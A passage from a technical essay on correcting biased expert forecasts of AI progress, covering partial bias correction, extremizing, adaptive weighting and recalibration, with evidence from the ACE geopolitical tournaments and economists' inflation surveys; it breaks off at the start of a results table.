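Subtracting the old 10-year bias helps only if s, the share of it the panel has already removed, is below one half. If the panel has removed a fifth, its new dates are 8 years late, and the correction makes them 2 years early. If it has removed four fifths, its dates are only 2 years late, and the correction makes them 8 years early. At one half, the correction turns a forecast 5 years late into one 5 years early. If the bias has grown, s is negative, and the correction still helps but removes too little.

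Blanc's (2016) dissertation on cash-flow forecasting at a large company, *Bias–Variance Aware Integration of Judgmental Forecasts and Statistical Models*, derives a more general threshold for when Theil's straight-line correction stops helping. If the forecasts' only fault is bias, the corrected and original forecasts do equally well when the bias has changed by as much as now remains, which is the one-half rule. If the forecasts also vary too much for how well they track the outcomes, the correction can still help after a larger change in bias, because the fitted line continues to reduce the excess variation. For example, if forecasts and outcomes both have a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is 0.5, and the remaining bias is 1, the bias can have changed by about 2.2 before the original forecasts are as accurate as the corrected ones. If the forecasts vary too little and the remaining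 bias is large, the correction stops helping after a smaller change, because the fitted line stretches the forecasts and magnifies the error from the outdated bias.

Blanc also found that a short record is often less of a problem than a change in the bias. If the bias is substantial and the data roughly follow a bell curve, ten to twenty past forecasts are usually enough for the corrected forecast to be more accurate than the original. But even with a long record, correction can make the forecast worse if the bias has since disappeared.

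### Correcting by part

An analyst rarely knows s, but she may have a rough idea of it. She can then subtract a fraction c of the old bias instead of all of it. With E(s) for her average guess and Var(s) for the variance around it,

expected squared bias = B² × [(1 − E(s) − c)² + Var(s)]

She can't do anything about the second term. The first is zero when

c = 1 − E(s)

An analyst who thinks the panel has probably removed about 30% of its original bias should therefore subtract 70% of that original bias. The formula also implies that subtracting all of it beats making no correction if E(s), the expected share already removed, is below one half. Subtracting half of it beats making no correction if E(s) is below three quarters.

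If every s from 0 to 1 seems equally likely to her, her best correction is to subtract half of B. When B is ten years, the typical miss (the square root of the average squared miss) is then 2.9 years, compared with 5.8 years if she subtracts all of B or none of it.

The advantage of the half correction depends partly on caring about squared errors. Suppose the panel is equally likely to have removed all of a ten-year bias or none of it. Subtracting five years leaves a five-year miss for certain. Subtracting ten leaves either no miss or a ten-year miss, which also averages five years, so someone who minds a ten-year miss exactly twice as much as a five-year one has no reason to prefer the half correction.

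The best fraction shrinks further when the analyst has to estimate B from a few questions. If single errors scatter around the bias with standard deviation σ, and the record holds m independent errors, the best fraction becomes

c = (1 − E(s)) × B² / (B² + σ²/m)

She doesn't know B², and the square of her estimate overstates it by σ²/m on average. She can therefore roughly estimate the last factor as 1 − (σ²/m)/(her estimate)². For example, if four milestones arrived ten years earlier than forecast on average and σ is ten years, then σ²/m is 25 and the factor is 1 − 25/100 = 0.75. With E(s) at one half, she should subtract 37.5% of the ten years, or 3.75 years.

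She should subtract even less if the forecasters have already reacted to the same four milestones. Part of the average error of ten years is luck, so the best total adjustment is 7.5 years. If the forecasters have already corrected for half of the average, or 5 years, she should subtract only the remaining 2.5.

Evidence from economists' forecasts supports partial correction. Liu and Vasnev (2026), in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, add about half of the last pooled error to the next pooled forecast. In their example of monthly forecasts of airline traffic in 1953, the better of two forecasting methods had a mean squared error of 188, the average of the two had 150, and the average with the half correction had 103. The correction didn't help every month. The pooled forecast was 20 too low in April, so the correction added 10 in May. But May's pooled forecast was already 3 too high, so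 the corrected forecast was 13 too high.

The best fraction of the last error to add back is the share that tends to persist, which an analyst can estimate from the correlation between successive errors. In the model above, that share is 1 − s, reduced by whatever part of each error is luck. In the 1953 data the correlation was about 0.54, which supports adding back half.

Croushore (2026), in *Improving Biased Forecasts in Real Time*, simulated an analyst who corrected US inflation forecasts every quarter by the average error of the previous five or ten years. Full correction raised the typical error by about 12% with the five-year average and 22% with the ten-year one. Half correction lowered the error by 1% with the five-year average and raised it by 7% with the ten-year one, and it beat full correction in every variant Croushore tried. The best variants halved the correction and applied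 it only when a statistical test detected a bias. They lowered the typical error by up to 6%, though no improvement was statistically significant.

### When both sides react to the last error

The model so far has one round. In practice the forecasters see how the last forecast turned out, and so does the analyst. Suppose she publishes the corrected pool, the outcome arrives, and both sides react to the published error. The forecasters shift their own dates by a share s of it, and the analyst adds all of it to her correction. If the published error is e, the forecasters' reaction changes the next one by −se and the analyst's reaction changes it by −e, so

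next published error = e − se − e = −se

The error changes sign every round, and its size is multiplied by s. Without the analyst, an error e would become (1 − s)e in the next round, keeping its sign. If she adds only a fraction c of the published error to her correction, the next error is (1 − s − c)e.

This table starts with dates that are ten years late. Negative numbers mean that the dates are too early.

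| Round | s = 0.2, no correction | s = 0.2, full | s = 0.2, half | s = 0.8, no correction | s = 0.8, full | s = 0.8, half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | −2 | 3 | 2 | −8 | −3 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 6.4 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 5.1 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −5.1 | −0.3 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 4.1 | 0.1 |

The full correction nearly eliminates slow learners' error in two rounds, but it keeps fast learners' forecasts swinging between too late and too early, when they would have fixed the problem themselves by round three. The half correction at least halves the error each round for any s between 0 and 1. If the forecasters overreact, so that s is above 1, the full correction makes the swings grow.

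The swings arise because the forecasters react to the analyst's overshoot as if it were their own. Suppose instead that the analyst also publishes the raw pool, the forecasters learn from that, and she subtracts the latest raw error. With s at 0.8, the corrected dates are then off by 10, −8, −1.6 and −0.3 years in successive rounds. The double correction still causes an overshoot in the second round, but the error then shrinks toward zero without changing sign again.

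Random error makes the fast-learner case worse. Suppose each published error includes a random part with a standard deviation of one year, and both the forecasters and the analyst react to the whole error because they can't separate the two parts. The bias then never settles at zero. With s at 0.8, its typical size in the long run is 0.8 years without correction and 3 years with the full correction, because the forecasters and the analyst both react to the same random error. With s at 0.2, once the original ten-year bias is gone, the typical size is 1.2 years with the full correction and 0.3 without it. Reacting fully to a single error helps while the bias is large but adds error afterwards.

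### The same problem in extremizing and weighting

Extremizing the forecasts of a crowd that has become calibrated worsens their expected score. If an event has true probability p and the forecast is q, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The factor of 1.73 moves a calibrated 70% forecast to 81%, which adds about 0.013 to the expected score of 0.21. Moving 90% to 98% adds only 0.006, but the logarithmic score penalizes that move about twice as heavily as the move from 70% to 81%, because it penalizes a 98% forecast so severely when the event doesn't happen.

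The halfway rule holds approximately here too. Suppose a crowd used to say 70% when the evidence justified 81%, and a factor of 1.73 corrected the error. Its members then learn to be bolder, as the Metaculus crowd did over several years, and say 75% on the same evidence. The old factor raises 75% to 87%, about six points too high, while the uncorrected forecast is about six points too low. If the members become any bolder, the analyst should leave the forecast uncorrected or fit a new factor.

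Weights based on track records go out of date when forecasters' accuracy changes. Suppose two unbiased forecasters have unrelated errors, one with a variance of 1 and the other with a variance of 4. The best weights are 0.8 and 0.2, which give the pooled forecast an error variance of 0.80, compared with 1.25 for equal weights. If the weaker forecaster then becomes as accurate as the other, the old weights give a variance of 0.68 and equal weights give 0.50. If her error variance falls further, to 0.5, her best weight is two thirds, but her old weight is only one fifth.

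The break-even point here is about 70% rather than one half. The old weights beat equal weights until the forecaster has closed about 70% of the original gap, when her variance is about 1.9. Weighting tolerates more learning than bias correction in this example because an outdated weight makes the pool less efficient but doesn't bias it. How fast a forecaster can improve depends on why she was weak. If most of her error was a constant bias, she can remove it as soon as she hears about it, and a low weight then gives good forecasts too little influence.

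### Four explanations for one record

If the analyst knew why errors were changing, she could predict the next one better. Past errors alone seldom show why. Suppose a panel's dates were ten years late for the milestones of one period and five years late for those of the next. All four sources of drift can produce these numbers, and they imply different things about the forecasts that the panel is making now:

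- If the members are learning and halve their error each time, the next dates will be about 2.5 years late.
- If half the members left and people without the bias replaced them, the error will stay at five years until the membership changes again.
- If the questions changed, the error may be five years on the new kind of question and still ten on the old kind.
- If AI progress slowed towards the pace that the panel had always assumed, the error will return to ten years when progress speeds up again.

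The record consists of two averages, so it can't separate four causes, several of which may be acting at once. More errors of the same kind help only if the causes would produce different patterns over time, and a panel with few resolved questions won't have enough errors to show a pattern. It is more useful to look at the forecasts of people who stayed on the panel, answers to an old question asked again in the same words, and direct measurements of how fast AI is improving.

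Forecasters may be biased for a time even if they use their information sensibly. Croushore discusses the possibility that they don't immediately recognize a change in the economy, make a run of errors in the same direction, and improve once they understand the change. An analyst looking back will find a clear bias in those years, but by the time the record is long enough to prove it, the forecasters may also have noticed it.

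### Following an error that moves

Several methods assume that the error changes and update their estimates of it as new data arrive. All of them require a choice of how quickly to discount old data, and discounting it quickly makes the estimates noisier.

The simplest method is to average errors over a recent window. *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* (2025) describes adjusting new forecasts by the average of the last few errors, which assumes that recent errors are a reliable guide. Suppose a panel forecasts a benchmark score every quarter. Its errors scatter around its current bias with a standard deviation of 6 points, and the bias moves at random by about 2 points a quarter. An analyst who uses only the last error typically misjudges the next quarter's bias by 6.3 points. If she averages the last twenty errors, she misjudges it by 5.5 points, mostly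 because the old ones no longer apply. Averaging the last five works best and reduces the typical miss to 4.0 points.

Discounting avoids the window's abrupt cutoff by giving every past error some weight, with less for older ones. In the benchmark example, the best weights fall by 28% with each quarter of age, which brings the typical miss down to 3.8 points. The drawback is that the estimate never converges, even if the bias is constant. In that case, the discounted average would stay about 2.4 points off, while a plain average would be 1.3 points off after twenty quarters and would keep improving.

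*Adjusting judgemental extrapolations using Theil's method and discounted weighted regression* (Goodwin, 1997) applied discounting to Theil's line. In its experiment, 100 people extended time series by eye, and Goodwin corrected their forecasts with and without discounting. The ordinary version seriously reduced accuracy on some series, because it can correct for biases that no longer apply. The discounted version never made the forecasts significantly worse. Goodwin proposed choosing the discount by trying several values on the last twelve observations, but many expert panels don't have that many.

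Discounting also works poorly when the change is sudden. In Blanc's example, there are 36 observations with a break in the middle, and each observation counts 10% more than the one before it. The 18 outdated observations still get about 15% of the weight, and the most recent ones get more than they should, which makes the estimate noisier. Blanc instead proposes testing for the break statistically and cutting the weight of everything before it by a further fraction. This works well if the break is real, but searching noisy data also turns up false breaks, and the analyst then gives good evidence too little weight.

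A Kalman filter is a more careful form of discounting. It tracks an estimate of the current bias and the uncertainty of that estimate. Before each new outcome, the uncertainty grows by the amount the bias could have moved since the last one. When the outcome arrives, the estimate moves part of the way towards the new error. It moves further when the estimate is more uncertain and less far when single errors are noisier. In the benchmark example it eventually moves 28% of the way each time, the same as with the best discounting. The filter does better when outcomes arrive at irregular intervals, because it gives the next error more weight after a long gap. But the analyst has to supply how noisy the errors are and how fast the bias moves, and a short record gives little information about how fast the bias moves.

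People have used Kalman filters on pooled forecasts, but usually to track something other than changes in the forecasters' errors. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2014), in *Probability Aggregation in Time-Series*, modelled forecasts from over 2,300 people on 166 international political questions, where a typical person answered a question only once or twice. The filter estimates the crowd's changing view of each event, including on days with few or no forecasts. The model also estimates how overconfident or underconfident each group of forecasters is, but it treats that bias as constant across all the questions, so the correction doesn't change over time.

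Delay in observing outcomes limits every method that learns from them. If the benchmark panel forecasts two years ahead, the latest measurable error comes from a forecast made two years ago, and the bias has had eight quarters to change since. The typical miss of even the best filter then rises from 3.8 to 6.5 points. Liu and Vasnev observed the same problem in their economic data, where the benefit of correction largely disappeared for forecasts four quarters ahead.

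### Tracking the best forecaster

Computer scientists have studied track-record weighting when the best forecaster changes over time. According to *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013), Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth were the first to do so. After each outcome, their algorithm, fixed share, multiplies each forecaster's weight by the probability she gave to what happened. It then takes a small fraction of every forecaster's weight and divides the total equally among all of them. If the fraction is 0, all past questions count equally, and if it is 1, the weights become equal again after every question.

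The second step stops anyone's weight from falling close to zero. Suppose Anna gives 80% to the right answer on twenty questions in a row, while Ben gives it 50%. Without sharing, Anna's weight ends up more than 12,000 times Ben's. If Ben then learns a better method and their accuracies swap, he needs another twenty questions to match her weight. If each of them instead gives up 5% of their weight to be shared after every question, Ben still has about 6% when he improves, and he overtakes Anna after five questions. Sharing makes the pool slightly less accurate while Anna is better, because it gives 78% to the right answer instead of 80%.

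*Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share* (2010) explains that the algorithm is guaranteed to do almost as well as someone who splits the record into segments in hindsight and picks the best forecaster for each. The shortfall the guarantee allows grows with the number of changes of forecaster. *Adapting to Non-stationarity with Growing Expert Ensembles* (2011) explains why by counting the possible histories, since there are many more ways to divide a record among forecasters when the best forecaster can change often.

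That count makes the guarantee weak when the record is short and the leader changes several times. Suppose there are ten forecasters and fifty questions. An analyst who spreads her weight evenly over all the possible histories can lose, in logarithmic score, at most the logarithm of their number relative to the best of them. Per question, that limit is 0.05 if the leader never changes, 0.28 if the leader changes twice and 0.55 if it changes five times. For comparison, answering 50% every time gives a loss of 0.69 per question. The guarantee covers the worst case, and the actual loss relative to the best history is usually much smaller.

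Such an algorithm can weight versions of the pool as well as individual people. An analyst could enter the uncorrected, half-corrected and fully corrected pools and let the algorithm shift weight among them as outcomes arrive. The analyst could then see from the weights whether the crowd has already corrected itself. This would take fewer outcomes than ranking fifty people, because there are only three forecasts to tell apart.

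### Online recalibration

Online recalibration updates the slope and intercept in log odds after every outcome instead of fitting them once. Gupta and Ramdas (2023) tested it in *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating* on artificial streams of 6,000 yes-or-no outcomes, using the first 1,000 to train a simple prediction model. In one stream, the share of "yes" outcomes fell from 95% to 5%. The original model became steadily worse, while the updated correction kept up with the change. In another, the data changed so much that the model's predictions became inversely related to the outcomes, and the updated slope became negative, which reversed the predictions.

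Gupta and Ramdas also tested a version that uses less computation by refitting the two numbers only once every hundred or so outcomes, and it performed well. Most panels that forecast AI have fewer than a hundred resolved questions in total, so this version would fit the numbers only once for them.

The method guarantees a total logarithmic score close to that of the best single slope and intercept chosen in hindsight, whatever the outcomes are. But if the crowd needed a slope of 1.7 for the first half of the record and 1 for the second, the best single slope is a compromise that suits neither half. With a hundred questions and a compromise slope of about 1.35, the bound for the algorithm that Gupta and Ramdas used allows an extra loss of about 1.6 per question compared with that compromise. A forecaster who always answers 50% loses only 0.69 per question in total.

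Gupta and Ramdas add a step called calibeating for cases where no slope and intercept would fit. It groups past forecasts by size and replaces each new forecast with the frequency observed in its group. If 85% of the events given a 70% to 80% chance happened, the next forecast in that range becomes 85%. Gupta and Ramdas credit Kuleshov and Ermon with the main idea, which is related to the work in *Estimating Uncertainty Online Against an Adversary* (2016). A version that chooses at random between neighbouring answers stays calibrated in the long run even if an opponent picks the outcomes. Forecasters who learn are a much milder problem than such an opponent, but the proof covers only the long run.

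### Methods that need no outcomes

Some methods look for change in the forecasts themselves, which arrive much faster than outcomes. For each moment in a question's history, *Kairosis* compares the spread of forecasts before and after to calculate the probability that the last important change happened then. It weights each forecast by the probability that it was made after that change, then takes the weighted median. On 650 Metaculus questions, this gave a Brier score of 0.137, compared with 0.143 for the plain median.

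This method detects changes in people's forecasts, which can differ from changes in their errors. If AI progress speeds up and nobody adjusts their forecast, the bias grows but the method detects no change. If good news moves everyone from 40% to 60%, the method detects a change even though the bias may be the same. The paper shows several questions on which the weighted median followed the crowd in the wrong direction, sometimes when the crowd was uncertain and its forecasts swung widely.

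Peker and Wilkening (2022), in *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs*, also ask each person to predict the average of the others' forecasts. These predictions help to find the point that extremizing should push forecasts away from. Someone with no private evidence should report the shared starting point and expect the others to be near it on average. Someone whose evidence points upward will report a higher figure and expect the others' average to fall between that figure and the starting point. Plotting people's predictions about the others against their own forecasts gives a line, and the shared starting point is where the prediction equals the forecast.

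If the fitted line is 0.42 + 0.4 × own forecast, it equals the forecaster's own forecast at 0.42/0.6, or 70%. Suppose the crowd's average is 60%. Extremizing away from 50% with a factor of 3 raises it to 77%. But the crowd started at 70%, so its private evidence must have lowered its forecast. Extremizing away from 70% with the same factor gives 38%.

Peker and Wilkening tested this on 910 tasks, most of them statements about science, American cities or football, and some about the prices of artworks. The plain average was on the wrong side of 50% in 284 tasks. Comparing the average with the estimated starting point gave the wrong direction in 207. Nearly all of that improvement came from false statements that the crowd had leaned towards believing. On true statements the method did worse, giving the wrong direction in 167 of 437 tasks, compared with 21 for the plain average. Its final probabilities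 were still better calibrated than those from extremizing away from 50%.

The method takes its middle point from the current question, so an outdated record can't distort its estimate of where the crowd started. Peker and Wilkening stress that their 2025 version needs no past data. It does need people who share a starting point and can judge what the others know, and each task in the study had about 80 to 100 participants. The method also doesn't determine how far to move the forecast from that starting point. Peker and Wilkening tried four factors, and the larger ones worked best on their tasks, but the right factor for another crowd depends on how underconfident that crowd is now.

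## Experiments: what the corrections gained and what feedback did to forecasters

The largest test of these corrections on real questions is a series of four tournaments that ran from 2011 to 2015. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, funded them under its Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) programme. The winning team tried many ways of pooling its forecasts and trained randomly chosen forecasters, so the tournaments give evidence on how well the corrections worked and on how far forecasters corrected themselves.

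### The ACE tournaments

Five university teams recruited volunteers, collected their probabilities and sent IARPA a pooled forecast for each open question every day. IARPA chose questions that mattered to US policy and would generally resolve within a year, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would lose office before 2012. It avoided events that looked less than 10% or more than 90% likely. After two years one team, the Good Judgment Project, was so far ahead that IARPA stopped funding the other four.

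*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analyses that team's first three years, in which 2,860 people made 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions. The average forecaster answered 65 questions, and the average question stayed open for 114 days. Forecasters got regular feedback. The project calculated each person's Brier score once ten questions had closed, updated it each time another closed, and ranked people on leaderboards.

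In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) report that the team's best pooling algorithm weighted forecasters differently, discounted older forecasts and extremized the result. They don't report what each step gained, but their scores show why discounting makes sense. Their Brier scores run from 0 to 2, and halving them gives the scale used so far. In the second year, untrained people working alone scored 0.23 on forecasts from a question's first week and 0.13 on forecasts from its last. The average participant made fewer than two forecasts per question, so a pool that ignored dates would still contain many first-week forecasts in the last week.

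### What extremizing and weighting gained

Powell, Satopää and colleagues, in *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, compared several ways of pooling the Good Judgment Project's forecasts on 462 questions, with about 500 forecasters per question. They also tried the same methods on 500 general-knowledge statements, each judged true or false by about 100 people. These are some of the average Brier scores:

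| Pooling method | ACE questions | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 0.098 | 0.171 |
| Average of log odds | 0.063 | 0.135 |
| Average of probabilities, extremized | 0.061 | 0.107 |
| Average of the five people with the best records | 0.054 | 0.107 |
| Skew-adjusted and extremized average | 0.046 | 0.098 |

About 20% of the ACE events happened, so someone who always answered 20% would have scored 0.16.

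Powell and colleagues split the questions into ten parts, fitted each correction on nine and scored it on the tenth, repeating this until they had tested on every part. They never tested a factor on the questions used to fit it, although they fitted the factors for early questions partly on later ones.

Extremizing lowered the ACE score by 38% and improved the forecast on about 85% of the questions. The fitted slope was about 3.4, roughly twice the factor of 1.73 that theory suggests for a large group whose overlap is unknown. Yet averaging log odds, with no fitting, did nearly as well. Much of the gain from extremizing therefore probably came from undoing the pull towards 50% that averaging probabilities causes.

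The fitted slopes were similar for the two sets of questions, but the intercepts differed significantly. On the general-knowledge statements, the average forecast was above 50% about three quarters of the time, although only half of the statements were true. Powell and colleagues suspect that the wording caused this, because the false statements were made by changing a few words in true ones and still sounded scholarly. If so, there is no reason to expect the same directional bias in another set of questions. The need to extremize carried over much better from the general-knowledge statements to the geopolitical questions.

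The right amount of extremizing varied even within ACE. Han and Budescu (2022) note in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* that experts' pooled forecasts needed less extremizing than non-experts' did, a finding from *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*. They also report that the Good Judgment Project found some cases where the best correction moved forecasts towards the middle.

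Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, worked with more than 1,300 experts and 69 events and used a formula with only one adjustable number, partly to guard against overfitting. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* is still sceptical, because even one adjustable number gives the analyst some freedom to suit the data. Powell and colleagues measured how much data a fit needs by drawing smaller samples from their own data. With ten questions, both extremizing methods did badly. In such a small sample, the average forecast can fall on the right side for every question, and then nothing in the data limits how large the slope should be.

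Track-record weighting did well in ACE, although it often fails in economics. Averaging the forecasts of the five people with the best records on the other questions beat extremizing a crowd of hundreds. Weighting needs long records and large differences in skill, and ACE had both. In *The psychology of intelligence analysis*, Mellers and colleagues (2015) describe the skill of 743 participants, who made more than 150,000 forecasts over two years, as surprisingly consistent over time.

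One ACE result tests whether weighting forecasters by their past accuracy improves later forecasts. After the first year, the project put its top 2% of forecasters, 60 people, into five elite teams. These were the first superforecasters. If luck had produced their scores, they would have slipped back towards the average in the second year, but Mellers and colleagues (2014) saw no sign of that. On forecasts from a question's last week, the elite teams scored about 0.035 and ordinary teams 0.08. Selection doesn't explain the whole gap, because the superforecasters also worked with each other and made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams.

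### Listening to a minority

The method with the best score in Powell and colleagues' comparison looks at the shape of the crowd's answers as well as their average. When a small group disagrees strongly with everyone else, the distribution has a long tail on that group's side. Statisticians measure this lopsidedness as skewness. The formula is

corrected log odds = a + b × (log odds of the average) + c × ∛(excess skewness)

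"Excess" skewness is what remains after the analyst subtracts the skewness of a smooth distribution with the same average and spread, because answers near 0% or 100% are always somewhat lopsided.

For example, if ninety people say 20% and ten say 90%, the average is 27%. Powell and colleagues suggest values of roughly −1, 4 and 2 for a, b and c. The first two terms alone turn 27% into 0.7%. The excess skewness here is about 1.9, and adding the third term gives 7.5%. The corrected forecast is still low, but the ten dissenters keep it from being almost certain.

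On the ACE questions this raised the share of forecasts on the right side of 50% from 91% to 95%. The sign of c is estimated from past results. It was positive in both data sets, which means that dissenting minorities tended to have useful information, but this may not hold for another crowd. If the dissenters on a panel always expected change too soon, c would be negative, and it would need to change again if they corrected that habit. Powell and colleagues recommend at least 30 resolved questions and 30 forecasts on each before using the adjustment.

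### Carrying a factor from one period to the next

Han and Budescu fitted a recalibration factor on one period and applied it to the next, a test that ACE's cross-validation leaves out. They used forecasts of euro-area inflation, growth and unemployment that economists gave the European Central Bank every quarter from 2001 to 2017. For each quantity, the economists assigned probabilities to a series of ranges.

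When Han and Budescu chose the best correction factor for each forecast after seeing the outcome, the score improved by 45% to 57% on average, but they say this overfits. The next table shows the realistic version, which applies the factor fitted to the previous period's pooled forecast. It lists the original score first, then the corrected score. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast for | Inflation | Growth | Unemployment |
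|---|---|---|---|
| Current year | 0.090 → 0.061 | 0.186 → 0.127 | 0.071 → 0.048 |
| Next year | 0.255 → 0.252 | 0.365 → 0.406 | 0.168 → 0.175 |
| Year after next | 0.275 → 0.365 | 0.320 → 0.472 | 0.263 → 0.305 |
| Five or six years ahead | 0.320 → 0.333 | 0.364 → 0.369 | 0.527 → 0.594 |

The old factor reduced the error in current-year forecasts by about a third. For forecasts two years ahead, it made the inflation score a third worse and the growth score almost 50% worse.

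Drift may be part of the reason, because nobody can fit a factor for five-year forecasts until five years have passed, but there are simpler explanations. Each factor came from one quarter's pooled forecast, and so from a single outcome, which is very little to learn from. The formula can also shift the whole forecast as well as change its confidence, because Han and Budescu apply it to cumulative probabilities, the chance that inflation falls in a given range or below it. In their worked example, a factor of 0.62 lowers the chance that inflation falls in the fifth range or below from 65% to 40%, which moves the whole forecast towards higher inflation. A factor that suits a year of surprisingly high inflation can therefore make the forecast worse when inflation is next surprisingly low, and surprises are larger at long range.

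### What training and feedback did

Psychologists were trying to reduce overconfidence long before ACE. In 1980 Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff published a study that Moore and colleagues call one of the most ambitious on the subject. Participants had 45 minutes of calibration training and then completed 22 one-hour test sessions. A study published in 2000 used six two-hour sessions. Both studies reduced overconfidence somewhat, but the benefit faded with time and carried over only partly to other tasks.

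In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) list these two studies and one by Benson and Önkal (1992) among those in which feedback improved calibration. They also criticize much of the earlier work for its short training sessions, which often lasted only 10 to 15 minutes and gave little chance to retest people later. According to their review, telling people about biases is the cheapest remedy but the least effective, and teaching a procedure, such as checking how often similar events have happened, works better.

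The Good Judgment Project's training was of the second kind and took at most an hour. It taught people to look up base rates, average several estimates, use statistical models where they could, and avoid both overconfidence and excessive caution. It also included a practice test with feedback on their accuracy. Chang and colleagues report that trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 12% better than the control group's in each of the four years.

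Moore and colleagues measured overconfidence as the gap between the probability people gave to the outcome they thought most likely and how often that outcome occurred. Because the project assigned people to the groups at random, the differences between groups are good evidence of what training and teamwork did:

| Group | Average confidence | How often right | Overconfidence, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
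| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| In a team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| In a team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training removed about half of the overconfidence of people working alone and three quarters of it in teams. Only the reduction for people working alone was statistically significant. The effect didn't fade over the tournament year, though it had in the earlier laboratory work.

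All four groups remained slightly overconfident on average, so none overcorrected as a group, but individuals varied a great deal. If their scores follow a bell curve, about 42% of the trained people working alone were underconfident, compared with 32% of the untrained. Much of that variation is luck on particular questions, so we can't conclude that 42% had overcorrected.

Experience improved forecasts much less than training did. Forecasters with two or three years in the tournament were about as well calibrated as those with one, even though they saw their Brier scores change each time a question closed. Chang and colleagues likewise found no significant gain in accuracy from having taken part the year before. Untrained veterans did no better than untrained newcomers in the second year and 9% worse in the third, though veterans had chosen to return, so the two groups may have differed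 in other ways.

When Moore and colleagues compared confidence and accuracy within questions, they found a small gap that persisted until the questions closed. In the raw figures, the gap shrank by 85%. Forecasters were 59.0% confident and right 57.0% of the time in the first month of the tournament, and 76.4% confident and right 76.1% of the time in the last month of the third year. Moore and colleagues warn that the mix of questions had changed between those months, so the smaller gap may not mean that forecasters became less overconfident.

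One reason forecasters learned so little from experience may be that a bias this small is hard to see in one's own results. Someone who is 65% confident on average and right 61% of the time needs about 500 resolved questions before the gap is twice its standard error. After 65 questions, the average in ACE, the standard error is still about 6 points, which is larger than the 4-point bias. A Brier score makes the bias even harder to see, because it doesn't show whether she should be bolder or more cautious.

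### The share of the bias that people removed

These results give rough values for s, the share of an old bias that forecasters have already removed. Subtracting the old bias helps only when s is below one half.

| What happened to the forecasters | Overconfidence, in points | Rough value of s |
|---|---|---|
| Another year of scored forecasting | no clear change | about 0 |
| Joined a team | 4.3 → 2.8 | 0.35 |
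| An hour of training, working alone | 4.3 → 2.0 | 0.53 |
| An hour of training, working in a team | 2.8 → 0.7 | 0.75 |
| Joined a team and had training | 4.3 → 0.7 | 0.84 |

The errors are small, so the values of s are uncertain. Still, suppose an analyst knew the old record of people working alone and subtracted 4.3 points from the confidence of those who had been trained. They would go from 2.0 points overconfident to 2.3 points underconfident, which is no improvement. The same correction would make trained teams, which were almost perfectly calibrated, 3.6 points underconfident.

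This applies to correcting people one at a time. Individuals in ACE were overconfident, most of all when they claimed certainty: events they called 100% likely happened 84% of the time. But the average of the same people's probabilities was underconfident, and extremizing improved it a great deal. Trained people gave slightly less confident forecasts and were right slightly more often, so the average of their forecasts should need more extremizing than it would without training. Teamwork reduces the need for extremizing, because people who have read each other's evidence share more information. The experiments don't show which effect is larger.

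### How far this carries over to AI

People taking a laboratory quiz can answer hundreds of questions and find out immediately whether they were right. Even then, what they learned carried over only partly to new tasks. This is a reason to doubt that feedback on this year's benchmark questions will much improve estimates of when machines will outdo humans at every task.

ACE is a closer match for short-range AI questions, such as what the record on a benchmark will be at the end of the year. These also resolve within months, and a regular panel member could collect several dozen of them. But many people answer an AI survey only once and never receive a score. For them, s from their own feedback is presumably near zero, as it was for untrained ACE forecasters, who received far more feedback. IARPA also left out questions with lopsided odds, and some of the most important AI questions are about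 unlikely disasters.

The biggest difference is that ACE's training dealt with overconfidence, whereas the worry about AI forecasts is often that they predict slower progress than occurs. Such a directional bias is much easier to notice. In the invented benchmark example, a panel's predictions were too low by 8, 12, 11 and 13 points, and anyone on that panel would have seen the pattern after four questions. Forecasters may also read about their misses in the news without ever being scored. So the finding that years of practice changed nothing could badly understate how quickly AI forecasters shift their dates once events have proved them wrong. None of these experiments measured that, so an analyst who wants a value of s for a directional bias has to look in forecasting records from outside the laboratory.

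## Long records outside AI: economists' surveys and election polls

Economists who forecast inflation and pollsters who survey voters have both had runs of errors in the same direction. Both groups read about their errors in the news and have tried to fix them. Their records go back decades, so we can check whether subtracting the latest known error would have improved the next forecast.

### Inflation forecasts that were too low, then too high

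The Survey of Professional Forecasters is a quarterly survey of economists for whom forecasting is a major part of the job. It began in 1968, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia took it over in 1990. The economists get the form just after the US government publishes its first estimates for the previous quarter. They forecast output, prices and other quantities for the current quarter and the next four. The usual pooled forecast is the median.

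Croushore (2008), in *An Evaluation of Inflation Forecasts from Surveys Using Real-Time Data*, examined the panel's forecasts of inflation over the coming year, made between 1971 and 2006. The average error over the whole period was less than 0.01 percentage points, but only because long runs of errors in opposite directions cancelled out. In the 1970s inflation rose much higher than the economists expected. When it fell in the early 1980s, they lowered their forecasts too slowly, so the forecasts were too high for a time. In the 1990s their forecasts were 0.7 points too high on average, when inflation averaged only 2.2%.

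Researchers who tested the forecasts in the early 1980s saw mostly the errors of the 1970s. They concluded that either the forecasters were irrational or the surveys didn't capture what they really expected. If so, correcting the forecasts should have been easy. Croushore simulated an analyst who tried it from 1978 onwards. Each quarter she averages the past errors, using only figures available at the time, and adds the average to the new forecast. Croushore repeated the exercise with the Livingston Survey, an older, twice-yearly survey of a wider group of economists. The table gives the typical miss in percentage points:

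| Survey | No correction | Average of all errors since 1971 | Average of last ten years | Average of last five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
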